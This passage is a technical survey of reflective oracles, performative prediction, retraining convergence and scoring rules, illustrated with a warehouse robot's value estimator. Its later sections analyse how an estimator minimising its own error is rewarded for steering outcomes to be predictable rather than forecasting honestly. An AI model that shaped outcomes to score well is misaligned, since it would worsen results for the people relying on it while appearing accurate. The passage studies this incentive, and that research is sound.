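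In general, only a weaker property, limit-computability, is possible. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm lists all queries. At stage k, it has a table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs each program for k steps and checks that the table fits what the programs have done so far. It then tries to extend the table to the next query while changing earlier answers only slightly. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table.

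There are only finitely many tables at each stage, so the algorithm completely replaces each entry only finitely many times, and the answers converge. A value estimator built on this algorithm would eventually get arbitrarily close to a self-consistent estimate. But if it outputs 0.7 today, its designers can't tell whether it will output 0.701 or 0.2 tomorrow.

### Agents whose hypotheses include their equals

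A reflective oracle can answer questions about a known world, but an agent usually has to learn which world it is in. The standard idealized learner is Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all programs that could have produced it, with more weight on shorter ones. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, chooses actions that maximize expected reward under a similar average. Both are uncomputable because they have to allow for programs that run forever, so neither is among the programs it considers. An AIXI agent therefore can't consider the hypothesis that its world contains itself or another AIXI agent.

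*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives Solomonoff induction and AIXI access to a reflective oracle. The Solomonoff predictor draws programs at random, favoring short ones, until one reproduces the bits seen so far, then outputs that program's next bit. This procedure is itself a program with an oracle, so the predictor can consider worlds that contain the predictor itself. It learns to predict any environment that a program with an oracle can generate, even one that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely. In that environment, the probability of each bit settles at 0.5.

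For agents, this leads to the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts with a grain of truth, meaning some belief, however weak, in the strategies the others actually use. But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so the set of strategies players consider must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

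Leike and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how easily a set of strategies can stop containing all the best responses to it. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One set contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these it faces, its best response is also in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best responses are no longer in the set. Adding the missing ones changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best responses again. Meulemans and colleagues describe a solution as a fixed point, meaning a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

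The set of all programs with access to one reflective oracle has this property. Leike and colleagues prove that an average over the set, weighted by an agent's beliefs, is also in the set. They also prove that programs with the oracle can calculate, to any chosen precision, the value of acting optimally. If the agent looks m steps ahead, everything later adds at most γᵐ to the scaled value. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps are enough for an error below 0.01. The agent can then pick the better action with one more query, so the optimal agent is in the set too.

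This is far from a practical estimator. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, looking 44 steps ahead means considering about 3 × 10²⁶ futures, and each probability in the sum requires its own oracle queries. In one respect, though, the reflective agents are easier to approximate than AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version within any chosen distance of optimal is. Reflective agents in a known computable environment have limit-computable optimal policies if they use the limit-computable oracle.

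A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good behavior when the agents don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins two-thirds of the time. The other always plays heads and wins one-third of the time, though it could win every time by exploiting the first agent's pattern. Each starts out nearly certain that departing from its routine will earn it a reward of 0 forever, so neither departs and neither learns that this belief is false. Their forecasts become accurate for the actions they take but can stay wrong for all others.

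The 2016 paper avoids this problem with Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. This makes it explore enough to learn. If all agents do this, the probability that each plays a nearly optimal response to the others approaches 1.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) fill a gap in the earlier work, which had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They also extend the limit-computable oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs and apply it to an agent uncertain about its own future behavior.

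Catt and colleagues proposed this agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead learns a model of its own policy, as it would learn to predict another agent. It values each possible action by assuming that it will then act as the self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. Practical systems similarly use a learned value estimate to avoid a long search. The original analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those its self-model could represent, but gave no set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the set of policies available to programs with a reflective oracle.

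Their results about games require all the agents to share one oracle, and they doubt that separate agents in the real world would do so. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

Meulemans and colleagues build self-prediction into the oracle. Their reflective universal inductor is a single predictor that averages over programs for whole universes that include the agent. These programs can query an oracle about whether the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, given the history so far, is greater than p. The predictor's forecasts therefore depend on programs that consult those same forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, but leave open whether it is unique.

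A reflective oracle has to assign some output to programs that run forever, which adds arbitrary amounts to the average. The inductor avoids this by leaving those programs out, but it requires all agents to start with the same prior beliefs and each program to limit how many oracle calls it makes before its next output. Exact planning can take infinitely many calls, so the agents can only plan approximately and for a limited number of steps.

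The inductor isn't computable either. It learns to predict every computable environment, and no computable predictor can do that, because someone could program an environment to output whichever bit that predictor gave the lower probability.

Predicting actions and observations together also changes what an action's value means. When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The causal agents in *Reflective Oracles* ignore this evidence and defect, whereas an agent that takes it into account when valuing actions can cooperate. Two estimators with equally accurate models of the world can therefore give different values to the same action.

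Self-prediction also creates a new way for an agent to be consistently wrong. Suppose a robot can take the main aisle, worth 0.5, or a side aisle that leads to a fork, where turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0. Its self-model gives it only a 20% chance of turning left, so the side aisle seems to be worth 0.2 and the robot takes the main aisle. The robot would turn left at the fork, but it never gets there, so it never corrects its self-model. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but with a long enough series of forks, the same error could occur at any fixed planning depth.

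Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen even to universal agents. For some versions of the prior that favors simple programs, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs include the true universe. This includes Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. But agents that plan further and further ahead, with errors that shrink toward zero, eventually act almost optimally according to their own beliefs.

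## When repeated retraining settles

Since nobody has a reflective oracle, designers who want a value estimator to be right about its own effects usually deploy it, collect the resulting experience, refit the estimator to that experience, and repeat. This procedure converged on the fixed point at 0.4 in the warehouse example but moved away from the fixed point at 0.6 in the bank example. Whether it settles depends mostly on how strongly the model affects the data.

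### Deploy, refit, repeat

Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimization, where "risk" means average loss. Designers deploy a model with parameters θ, collect data from D(θ), find the parameters G(θ) that best fit those data, and deploy the model with those parameters next.

For the warehouse robot, θ is the weights of its value network. Deploying the network means letting the robot plan with it for, say, a week. D(θ) is the distribution of records from such a week, each of which pairs a planned route with how well the delivery went. The records depend on θ because it affects the robot's choices and how designers and other drivers react. The network is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ, meaning that refitting it to data from D(θ) leaves its weights unchanged.

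Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether a model is stable, designers only need to refit it to its own data, without deploying any other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data it would produce.

The basic theory assumes that D has no memory. If the robot uses the same estimator in March and in June, the records must follow the same distribution both times.

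### The convergence theorem

The theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper uses three constants.

- **α** measures how sharply the loss curves. On any fixed set of data, the slope of the average loss at a distance d from the best fit is at least αd. A loss with α > 0 is called strongly convex.
- **β** limits how much the data affect that slope. If a data point moves by a distance d, the slope of its loss changes by at most βd. Perdomo and colleagues require the same when the parameters move, but the proof below uses only the condition on the data.
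- **L** is the sensitivity of the distribution map, as in the existence theorem. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most Ld.

Let ρ = Lβ/α. If ρ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

To see why, take any two models θ and φ, and write ‖θ − φ‖ for the distance between them.

1. On φ's data, the average loss has its minimum at G(φ), so its slope there is 0.
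2. θ's data are at most L‖θ − φ‖ away from φ's data. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βL‖θ − φ‖.
3. On θ's data, the minimum is at G(θ). The slope at G(φ) is therefore at least α‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Steps 2 and 3 together give α‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βL‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by α gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖

(If a best fit lies on the edge of the allowed range, the slope there may not be 0, but a similar argument works with inequalities.) Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when ρ < 1, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point. There can't be two, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. The inequality also shows that t rounds of retraining multiply a model's starting distance from the fixed point φ by at most ρᵗ.

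The theorem is easy to check when the model is a single estimate v. Let the squared error be ½(v − y)², where y is 1 for a punctual parcel and 0 for a late one. Its derivative with respect to v is v − y, so α = β = 1 and ρ = L. The best fit is again g(v), and L is the largest absolute slope of g. With g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v, ρ is 0.5.

Now suppose many robots share the estimator and crowd into the bay when it looks good, so that g(v) = 1.1 − 1.2v, cut off at 0 and 1. g still has a fixed point, at 0.5, but ρ is 1.2.

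| Round | g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v | g(v) = 1.1 − 1.2v |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.707 |

In the first case, the distance to 0.4 halves each round. In the second, the distance to 0.5 grows by a fifth each round until the estimate reaches 0 in round 9, after which it alternates between 1 and 0.

Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Cutting an error to a hundredth of its size takes 7 rounds if ρ = 0.5 and 459 if ρ = 0.99. A long planning horizon also makes the condition harder to meet. If a situation repeats forever and raising the estimate by 1 changes the utility of each step by κ, the total value changes by κ/(1 − γ). The theorem then guarantees convergence only if κ is below 0.1 when γ = 0.9, or below 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

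### How much data each round needs

The theorem assumes that designers know D(θ) exactly, but in practice they have only a finite number of records, and an error in one round affects the data in the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how these errors accumulate. They prove that when ρ < 1 and each round has many records, the estimate after any given number of rounds is approximately normally distributed around the value it would have had with unlimited data.

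For the first reaction map, suppose that each round has 100 deliveries. Near v = 0.4, the sampling error in a refitted estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.049. Half of each round's error carries over to the next round, a quarter to the round after, and so on. The accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 0.057, only slightly more than the error from a single round. If g had a slope of 0.9 at the same fixed point, the accumulated error would have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

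To calculate such a margin, designers need to know how strongly one round affects the next. Li and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered versions of the model alongside the original, as a company might try slightly different prices in different markets.

### When the condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the data is y = Lθ. The loss is linear in θ, so α = 0. If θ starts positive, y is positive and the best fit is θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small L is, even though θ = 0 is stable. Retraining can also alternate when ρ is exactly 1. For example, the reaction map g(v) = 1 − v sends 0.6 to 0.4 and back.

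These examples show that no weaker condition on α, β and L guarantees that retraining settles. Retraining can still settle when ρ is above 1, because L is the steepest reaction anywhere and retraining may never come near the steep part. In the bank run example, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at 0.6, but retraining still settles at 0.1 or 0.9.

Smaller updates can also help. If designers move the crowded-bay estimate only halfway to its new target in each round, the update becomes 0.55 − 0.1v, and 0.6 goes to 0.49 and then to 0.501. Each update is a gradient step, a small move down the slope of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated gradient steps converge too, but this guarantee requires a weaker reaction than the guarantee for full retraining does. Even for very small steps, L must be below α/(α + β), which is 0.5 in the warehouse. They leave open whether small steps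 are less reliable in some cases or whether a better proof would give them the same guarantee as full retraining.

Their simulations suggest that the theoretical conditions for convergence are stricter than necessary. The simulations used records of 18,357 loan applicants and a model that predicted who would default. Applicants reacted to each new model by changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when this reaction was weak and diverged when it was strong. None of the runs with gradient steps met the theoretical condition, but those with weak reactions still converged.

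### Neural networks

The convergence theorem, like the existence theorem, excludes most neural networks because their loss isn't convex in the weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the network's predictions instead of its weights. Squared error meets this requirement for any network. They also let the data depend on the predictions instead of the weights, which suits a value estimator because a planner uses only the estimator's outputs.

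In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter condition on the data. Models with similar predictions must lead to similar data distributions, as measured by the χ² divergence, which compares how likely each data point is under the two distributions. The divergence is infinite if one model produces data that could never occur under the other. They show that the older distance measure is not enough by constructing a case where retraining alternates between two models forever, however weakly the data reacts to the model.

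A robot that always takes the highest-rated route violates this condition. If a small change in the estimates moves the gate ahead of the bay, records of the gate replace records of the bay. A robot that tries every route with some minimum probability avoids this particular problem.

Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theorem on loan data with a network of six hidden units. In their simulation, an applicant is rejected with a probability equal to the model's prediction plus a constant δ. Rejected applicants then draw new values for the features that are easy to change. Predictions range from 0 to 1 − δ, so a larger δ leaves the model less influence over who is rejected. For neural networks, the equivalent of ρ is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 if δ is above about 0.67. Retraining converged for δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as predicted. The theorem doesn't cover the other two values they tried, 0.1 and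 0.4.

For neural networks, the guarantee is also only approximate. Retraining gets within some distance of the stable predictions, and that distance depends on how closely the network can approximate the best possible fit.

### Using data from earlier rounds

Designers normally keep their old records, so they can refit the model to a weighted combination of past data sets instead of only the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they do.

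Averaging can help in the crowded bay. Suppose designers always set the next estimate to the average of the last two on-time rates. The estimates 0.6 and 0.38 produced on-time rates of 0.38 and 0.644, so the next estimate is 0.512. The following estimates are 0.565, 0.454 and 0.489, and they eventually settle at about 0.5. Averaging works here because the two errors have opposite signs. If g had a slope of +1.2, both errors would have the same sign, and the estimate would still move away from the fixed point.

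Khorsandi and colleagues prove a general guarantee under conditions close to those of Mofakhami and colleagues. It requires their counterpart of ρ to be below 1 when retraining uses only the latest data, but only below 2/√3, or about 1.155, when it uses an average of the last two rounds. Their proof also covers longer averages, but two rounds gave the best threshold.

There are also proven limits on how fast retraining can converge. Under the assumptions of the 2020 theorem, there are problems where each round of ordinary retraining shrinks the error to no less than ρ times its previous value, so the theorem's bound can't be tightened. On some problems, no weighting of past data sets can shrink the error to less than ρ/2 times its previous value per round.

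In a credit-scoring simulation, Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much each model's loss changed when the data reacted to its deployment. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Windows of more than two rounds helped further, but by less and less, while the time and memory needed per round grew in proportion to the window.

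### Just above ρ = 1

A cleverer search method might find a stable point where retraining fails. This is easy with a single estimate. Designers of the crowded bay could raise the estimate whenever it was too low, lower it whenever it was too high, and halve the search range each time. The search is harder for a value network, which has thousands or billions of parameters.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete even if ρ is only slightly above 1, so an efficient method that works in general is unlikely to exist. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. An efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria in games, but no such method is known.

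The proof turns an arbitrary fixed-point problem into a retraining problem. Suppose T is a continuous function from a set of points to itself, and we want an x with T(x) = x. Imagine a world that responds to a model x with the data point

z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is a small positive number. Let the loss be ½‖x − z‖². The best fit to the data is then z itself, so x is stable exactly when x = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), which simplifies to x = T(x). Anyone who can find the stable model can therefore solve the original problem.

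For this loss, α = β = 1, so ρ = L. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most 3, then ρ is at most (1 − λ) + 3λ = 1 + 2λ. With λ = 0.01, this bound is 1.02. A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1, but it also shrinks every error by the factor λ, so designers need to find the stable point to a finer precision ε.

The problem remains hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data are an affine function of the model (linear plus a constant). Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for ρ up to 1 + ε/0.0147, or about 1.07 if ε = 0.001. The difficulty comes from keeping every parameter between 0 and 1. Without that constraint, finding the fixed point would only require solving a system of linear equations.

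Efficient methods exist when ρ is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give one that works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than about ε⁴. A 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas allows an excess of about ε, though its running time grows much faster as ε shrinks. The problem becomes hard once ρ is even slightly beyond that range.

They also prove a limit without relying on any unproven assumption about PPAD. If a method can learn about the world only by proposing a model and seeing the best fit to the resulting data, the number of proposals it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that designers who can simulate the distribution map can retrain as often as they like without deploying anything. An agent with a good world model that includes its estimator could do the same when planning, and so skip these trials. But the calculation can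 still be intractable, because the PPAD result applies even when the world's reaction to each model is fully known.

Designers could instead force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that increases α, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful stable points. In the crowded bay, adding ¼v² to the loss raises α from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the retraining factor to 0.8. Retraining with the new loss settles at an estimate of about 0.41, but with that estimate 61% of parcels arrive on time, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2.

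### Being right on average

Perdomo concluded in 2025 that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the events react to the forecasts. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above because the two define success differently.

Anagnostides and colleagues look for a single model that is the best fit to its own data. Perdomo's randomized predictor only has to make its errors average out under a chosen list of tests. Each test c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of a situation x and a forecast p. The predictor succeeds if the average of

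c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to 0 for every test on the list, where y is the outcome. A test that always equals 1 checks whether forecasts are right overall. Another might give weight only to deliveries in the rain. With 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and a million rounds, Perdomo's bound keeps every one of these averages within about 0.021 of 0, with a probability of 95%.

This is also a form of stability. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that no model in a set of rivals would have a lower average loss on the data the predictor produced, provided the tests include the rivals' forecasts. The hardness result doesn't apply, because a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is.

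Perdomo's theorem allows forecasts to change outcomes but not the situations in which they are made. This restriction matters for agents because a value estimator changes both. For example, a robot whose value estimates lead it to avoid the bay has no bay deliveries to forecast.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove this restriction. Their result uses regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. With a "no-regret" method, the average regret per round shrinks toward 0 whatever data arrive. They prove that if designers run such a method for T rounds and then pick one of the T models at random, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

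The main step of the proof uses the fact that no-regret methods work even against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the data. They therefore also work when the data in each round come from the distribution that the current model causes. Chance differences between the data and their distribution average out to 0 in expectation, so only the regret remains.

Refitting a model to all the data collected so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. The average regret shrinks roughly as (log T)/T, even when ρ is well above 1. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, gradient steps give a slower rate of 1/√T. In the parcel example with a cutoff, 80% of parcels arrive on time if the estimate is at most 0.5, and 20% otherwise. Ordinary retraining makes the estimate alternate between 0.8 and 0.2. If designers start at 0.5 and always refit to the whole record,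 the estimates are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.56 and so on, gathering around 0.5.

Each individual estimate in this example is still wrong by at least 0.3. The mixture is stable only in the sense that no fixed estimate would have done better on the same data. That gives designers most of what they need if they want retraining to stop oscillating, but it is little help for planning that depends on the value of today's route.

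Finding a precise mixture this way can require deploying many different models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses the minimax theorem of game theory to prove, without running a learning method, that stable mixtures exist. It then builds on this proof to find them with fewer deployments.

### Worlds that remember

People and organizations often react to a new model gradually, and their reaction may depend on earlier models. In work that Khorsandi and colleagues summarize, Brown and colleagues (2022) let the data depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population. If this dependence is smooth and weak enough, retraining converges to a model and a population that no longer change.

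Slow reactions can even make retraining more stable. Suppose drivers change their habits slowly, so that in each round the crowded bay's on-time rate moves only halfway from its last level to 1.1 − 1.2v. If the estimate and the rate both start at 0.6 and designers refit every round, the estimate goes to 0.49 and then 0.501, as it did with half-sized updates. If designers instead wait for the drivers to settle before each refit, the rate moves all the way to 1.1 − 1.2v and the estimate swings ever more widely, so waiting for clean data can make a stable loop unstable.

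Farina and Perdomo extend their result to worlds where the data depend on the entire history of deployed models. Earlier results for such worlds all required the data to react smoothly and weakly to the models.

### Agents that act on what they learn

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's policy affects which situations it meets, but the rules of the environment stay the same. In performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another also depend on the policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about.

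*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the approach shared by earlier work, in which the agent treats the environment its current policy produced as fixed, solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem there, adopts the solution and repeats. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues had already compared repeated risk minimization to an agent that collects a batch of experience under one policy and then works out the best policy offline.

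Acting on the estimates makes oscillation more likely, because an optimal policy can change completely when the order of two values reverses. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses the bay with probability p and other vehicles adapt, so that the bay is worth 0.9 − 0.8p. The front gate is always worth 0.3. If the robot always uses the bay, the bay is worth 0.1, so the retrained robot switches to the gate. The bay is then worth 0.9, and the robot switches back after the next retraining. The stable policy is p = 0.75, where both routes are worth 0.3, but retraining never reaches it from p = 0 or p = 1.

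Mandal and colleagues prove that a regularized version of the procedure, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme policies, converges if both the rewards and the transition probabilities react weakly enough to the policy. In the warehouse, designers could subtract 0.4 × (p² + (1 − p)²) from the expected value. Starting from p = 1, retraining then gives 0.375, 0.6875 and 0.531, and converges to about 0.583. At that point the bay is worth 0.43 and the gate 0.3, so the robot uses the bay less than it would if it only maximized its estimated value. As with the penalty on the value estimate, the procedure settles because the designers have changed the condition a fixed point must meet.

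*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies stability for random mixtures of policies in this setting. It drops the requirement that rewards and transitions react weakly, which it considers too strong.

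## What training rewards instead of self-consistency

Repeated retraining compares models on data that designers have already collected, so it can settle only on a stable model. Designers may instead judge an estimator by its error while in use. The estimate with the lowest error is then often not self-consistent, because an estimator can lower its error either by forecasting the outcome better or by making the outcome easier to forecast.

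### Stable and optimal estimates

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces itself. A stable model only has to fit its own data at least as well as any other model would fit that same data.

In the warehouse, a parcel arrives on time with probability g(v) = 0.2 + 0.5v, because a higher estimate makes the robot reserve the loading bay more often. The squared error of an estimate v is (v − 1)² if the parcel is on time and v² if it is late. The expected squared error is therefore

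g(v)(v − 1)² + (1 − g(v))v² = v² − 2v·g(v) + g(v) = 0.2 + 0.1v

Expected squared error is lowest at v = 0, although the only self-consistent estimate is 0.4. This is because the error is the sum of (v − g(v))², which measures how wrong the estimate is, and g(v)(1 − g(v)), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Estimate v | Actual probability g(v) | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected error |
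|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

An estimate of 0 is wrong by 0.2, but it makes deliveries easier to predict, because the robot then never reserves the bay and 80% of parcels arrive late. Designers who select for the lowest error would get the worst delivery record any estimate can produce.

Squared error rewards predictable outcomes, whether parcels are late or on time. If g(v) were 0.3 + 0.5v, the self-consistent estimate would be 0.6, but an estimate of 1 would have the lowest error, and 80% of parcels would arrive on time. For a quantity such as total reward, the expected squared error is (v − g(v))² plus the variance of the outcome. If that variance is the same for every v, the incentive to make outcomes predictable disappears, and any self-consistent estimate has the lowest possible error.

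An optimal estimate can exist even when no estimate is self-consistent. In the example where designers edit the estimator if its estimate exceeds a cutoff, an estimate of 0.5 has the lowest expected error, 0.25, even though 80% of parcels then arrive on time.

The bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has three fixed points, but none minimizes expected squared error. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected error of 0.09. The best forecast is 1, with an expected error of 0.054, because a run follows with probability 0.946 if the newspaper's AI announces that one is certain.

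Optimal forecasts can also be too extreme in both directions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts two kinds of coin flip, one biased toward heads and the other toward tails, and each coin's bias moves with the forecast. With one choice of the example's constants, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads for the first kind and 25% for the second, and both forecasts are correct. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, while the actual probabilities are 77% and 23%.

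### How far apart they can be

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. Their bound uses the curvature α and the sensitivity L from the convergence theorem, and a constant K such that moving a data point changes its loss by at most K times the distance moved. Let d be the distance between a stable model θ and an optimal model φ.

1. On θ's data, θ is the best fit, so φ's average loss is higher than θ's by at least ½αd².
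2. Because φ is optimal, its loss on its own data is no higher than θ's loss on θ's data. Moving from θ's data to φ's data must therefore lower φ's loss by at least ½αd².
3. The two sets of data are at most Ld apart, so this move changes φ's loss by at most KLd.

It follows that ½αd² ≤ KLd, so d ≤ 2KL/α. For squared error in the warehouse, α = 2 and L = 0.5. K is 1 because changing a parcel from late to punctual changes the squared error by at most 1. The bound is therefore 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4.

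This does not guarantee that a stable model performs well. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all. A simple version has one parameter θ between −1 and 1. Deploying θ produces the data point z = 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. The best fit to any z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 and the model approaches 0. But a model's loss on its own data is

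½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ²

which is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. Retraining converges smoothly to the worst model available. The bound of Perdomo and colleagues is 1.6 here, which is useless because no allowed model is more than 1 away from 0. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the stable model's loss would exceed the optimal one's by 30 instead of 0.3.

This loss equals the squared error ½(θ − z)² minus ½z², so it rewards a model for pushing the data away from 0. Retraining does not optimize for this effect because it holds the data fixed. Under squared error alone, θ = 0 would be optimal as well as stable.

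Miller and colleagues find that the loss models have on their own data is convex if ρ = Lβ/α is below ½ and the data meet a further condition on how they respond to mixtures of models. Designers can then find the optimum by moving downhill. This threshold is half the value of ρ at which the guarantee for retraining fails. The warehouse is exactly at the threshold, so its expected error is a straight line. If g had a constant slope above 0.5, the line would become an arch, and the lowest error would be at 0 or 1.

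### Scoring rules when the forecast matters

A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if, when the forecast has no influence on the outcome, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The negative of the squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which language models are trained to maximize on text.

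A curve represents each strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events. Let C(v) be the expected score of an honest report when the event has probability v. For squared error, C(v) = −v(1 − v), a U-shaped curve that is lowest at 0.5. If a forecaster reports v but the true probability is q, its expected score is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at v:

C(v) + C′(v)(q − v)

The curve bends upward, so this line lies below it everywhere except at v. If q is fixed, the honest report v = q is therefore best. But if the report determines the probability, then q = g(v), and a small increase in v changes the expected score at the rate

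C″(v)(g(v) − v) + C′(v)g′(v)

At a fixed point, g(v) = v, so only the term C′(v)g′(v) remains. Unless this term is 0, the forecaster can improve its score by moving away from the fixed point. For the warehouse estimate of 0.4, the term is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so a lower report scores better.

Oesterheld and colleagues, who call a report honest if it is a fixed point, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point v* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction map with v* as its only fixed point for which another report scores higher. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true, g(v) = v. Every report is then honest and scores C(v), and because C is strictly convex, some other report v′ beats v*. They then pull the reaction map slightly toward v*:

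g(v) = (1 − λ)v + λv*

For any λ above 0, v* is the only fixed point. But a small enough λ hardly changes the score of v′, so v′ still scores better than v*. For example, if v* = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, a report of 0 leads to a probability of 0.04. Its expected squared error is also 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the honest report of 0.4.

Such cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues draw reaction maps at random from a distribution over smooth functions that gives no single value or slope a positive probability. They prove that, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point. For squared error, such a fixed point would have to be at 0.5, where C is flat, or at a point where g is flat, and a random curve almost never has a fixed point at either kind of point.

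The error does have a limit. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change above must be 0, which gives

|v − g(v)| = |g′(v)| × |C′(v)| / C″(v)

For squared error, the right-hand side is |g′(v)| × |v − 0.5|, so an optimal report is wrong by at most L/2. If the warehouse map had a slope of 0.25 and the same fixed point, g(v) = 0.3 + 0.25v, the optimal report would be 0.35 and the actual probability 0.3875. The error would be 0.0375, compared with 0.2 at the original slope of 0.5.

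Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes under 948 random linear reaction maps. On average, the optimal forecast was 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. The general bounds were loose in these cases. Accuracy depended more on the location of the fixed point than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome.

For yes-or-no events, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule for which C′/C″ is small everywhere. One choice is C(v) = e^(kv), for which the ratio is 1/k. With k = 50, the optimal report in the warehouse is 0.42 and the actual probability is 0.41. But this rule penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is ⅔ as when it is ½, so a model trained with it might learn to forecast accurately only near the top of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that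 every rule that guarantees a small error has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reaction maps of a given strength.

### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

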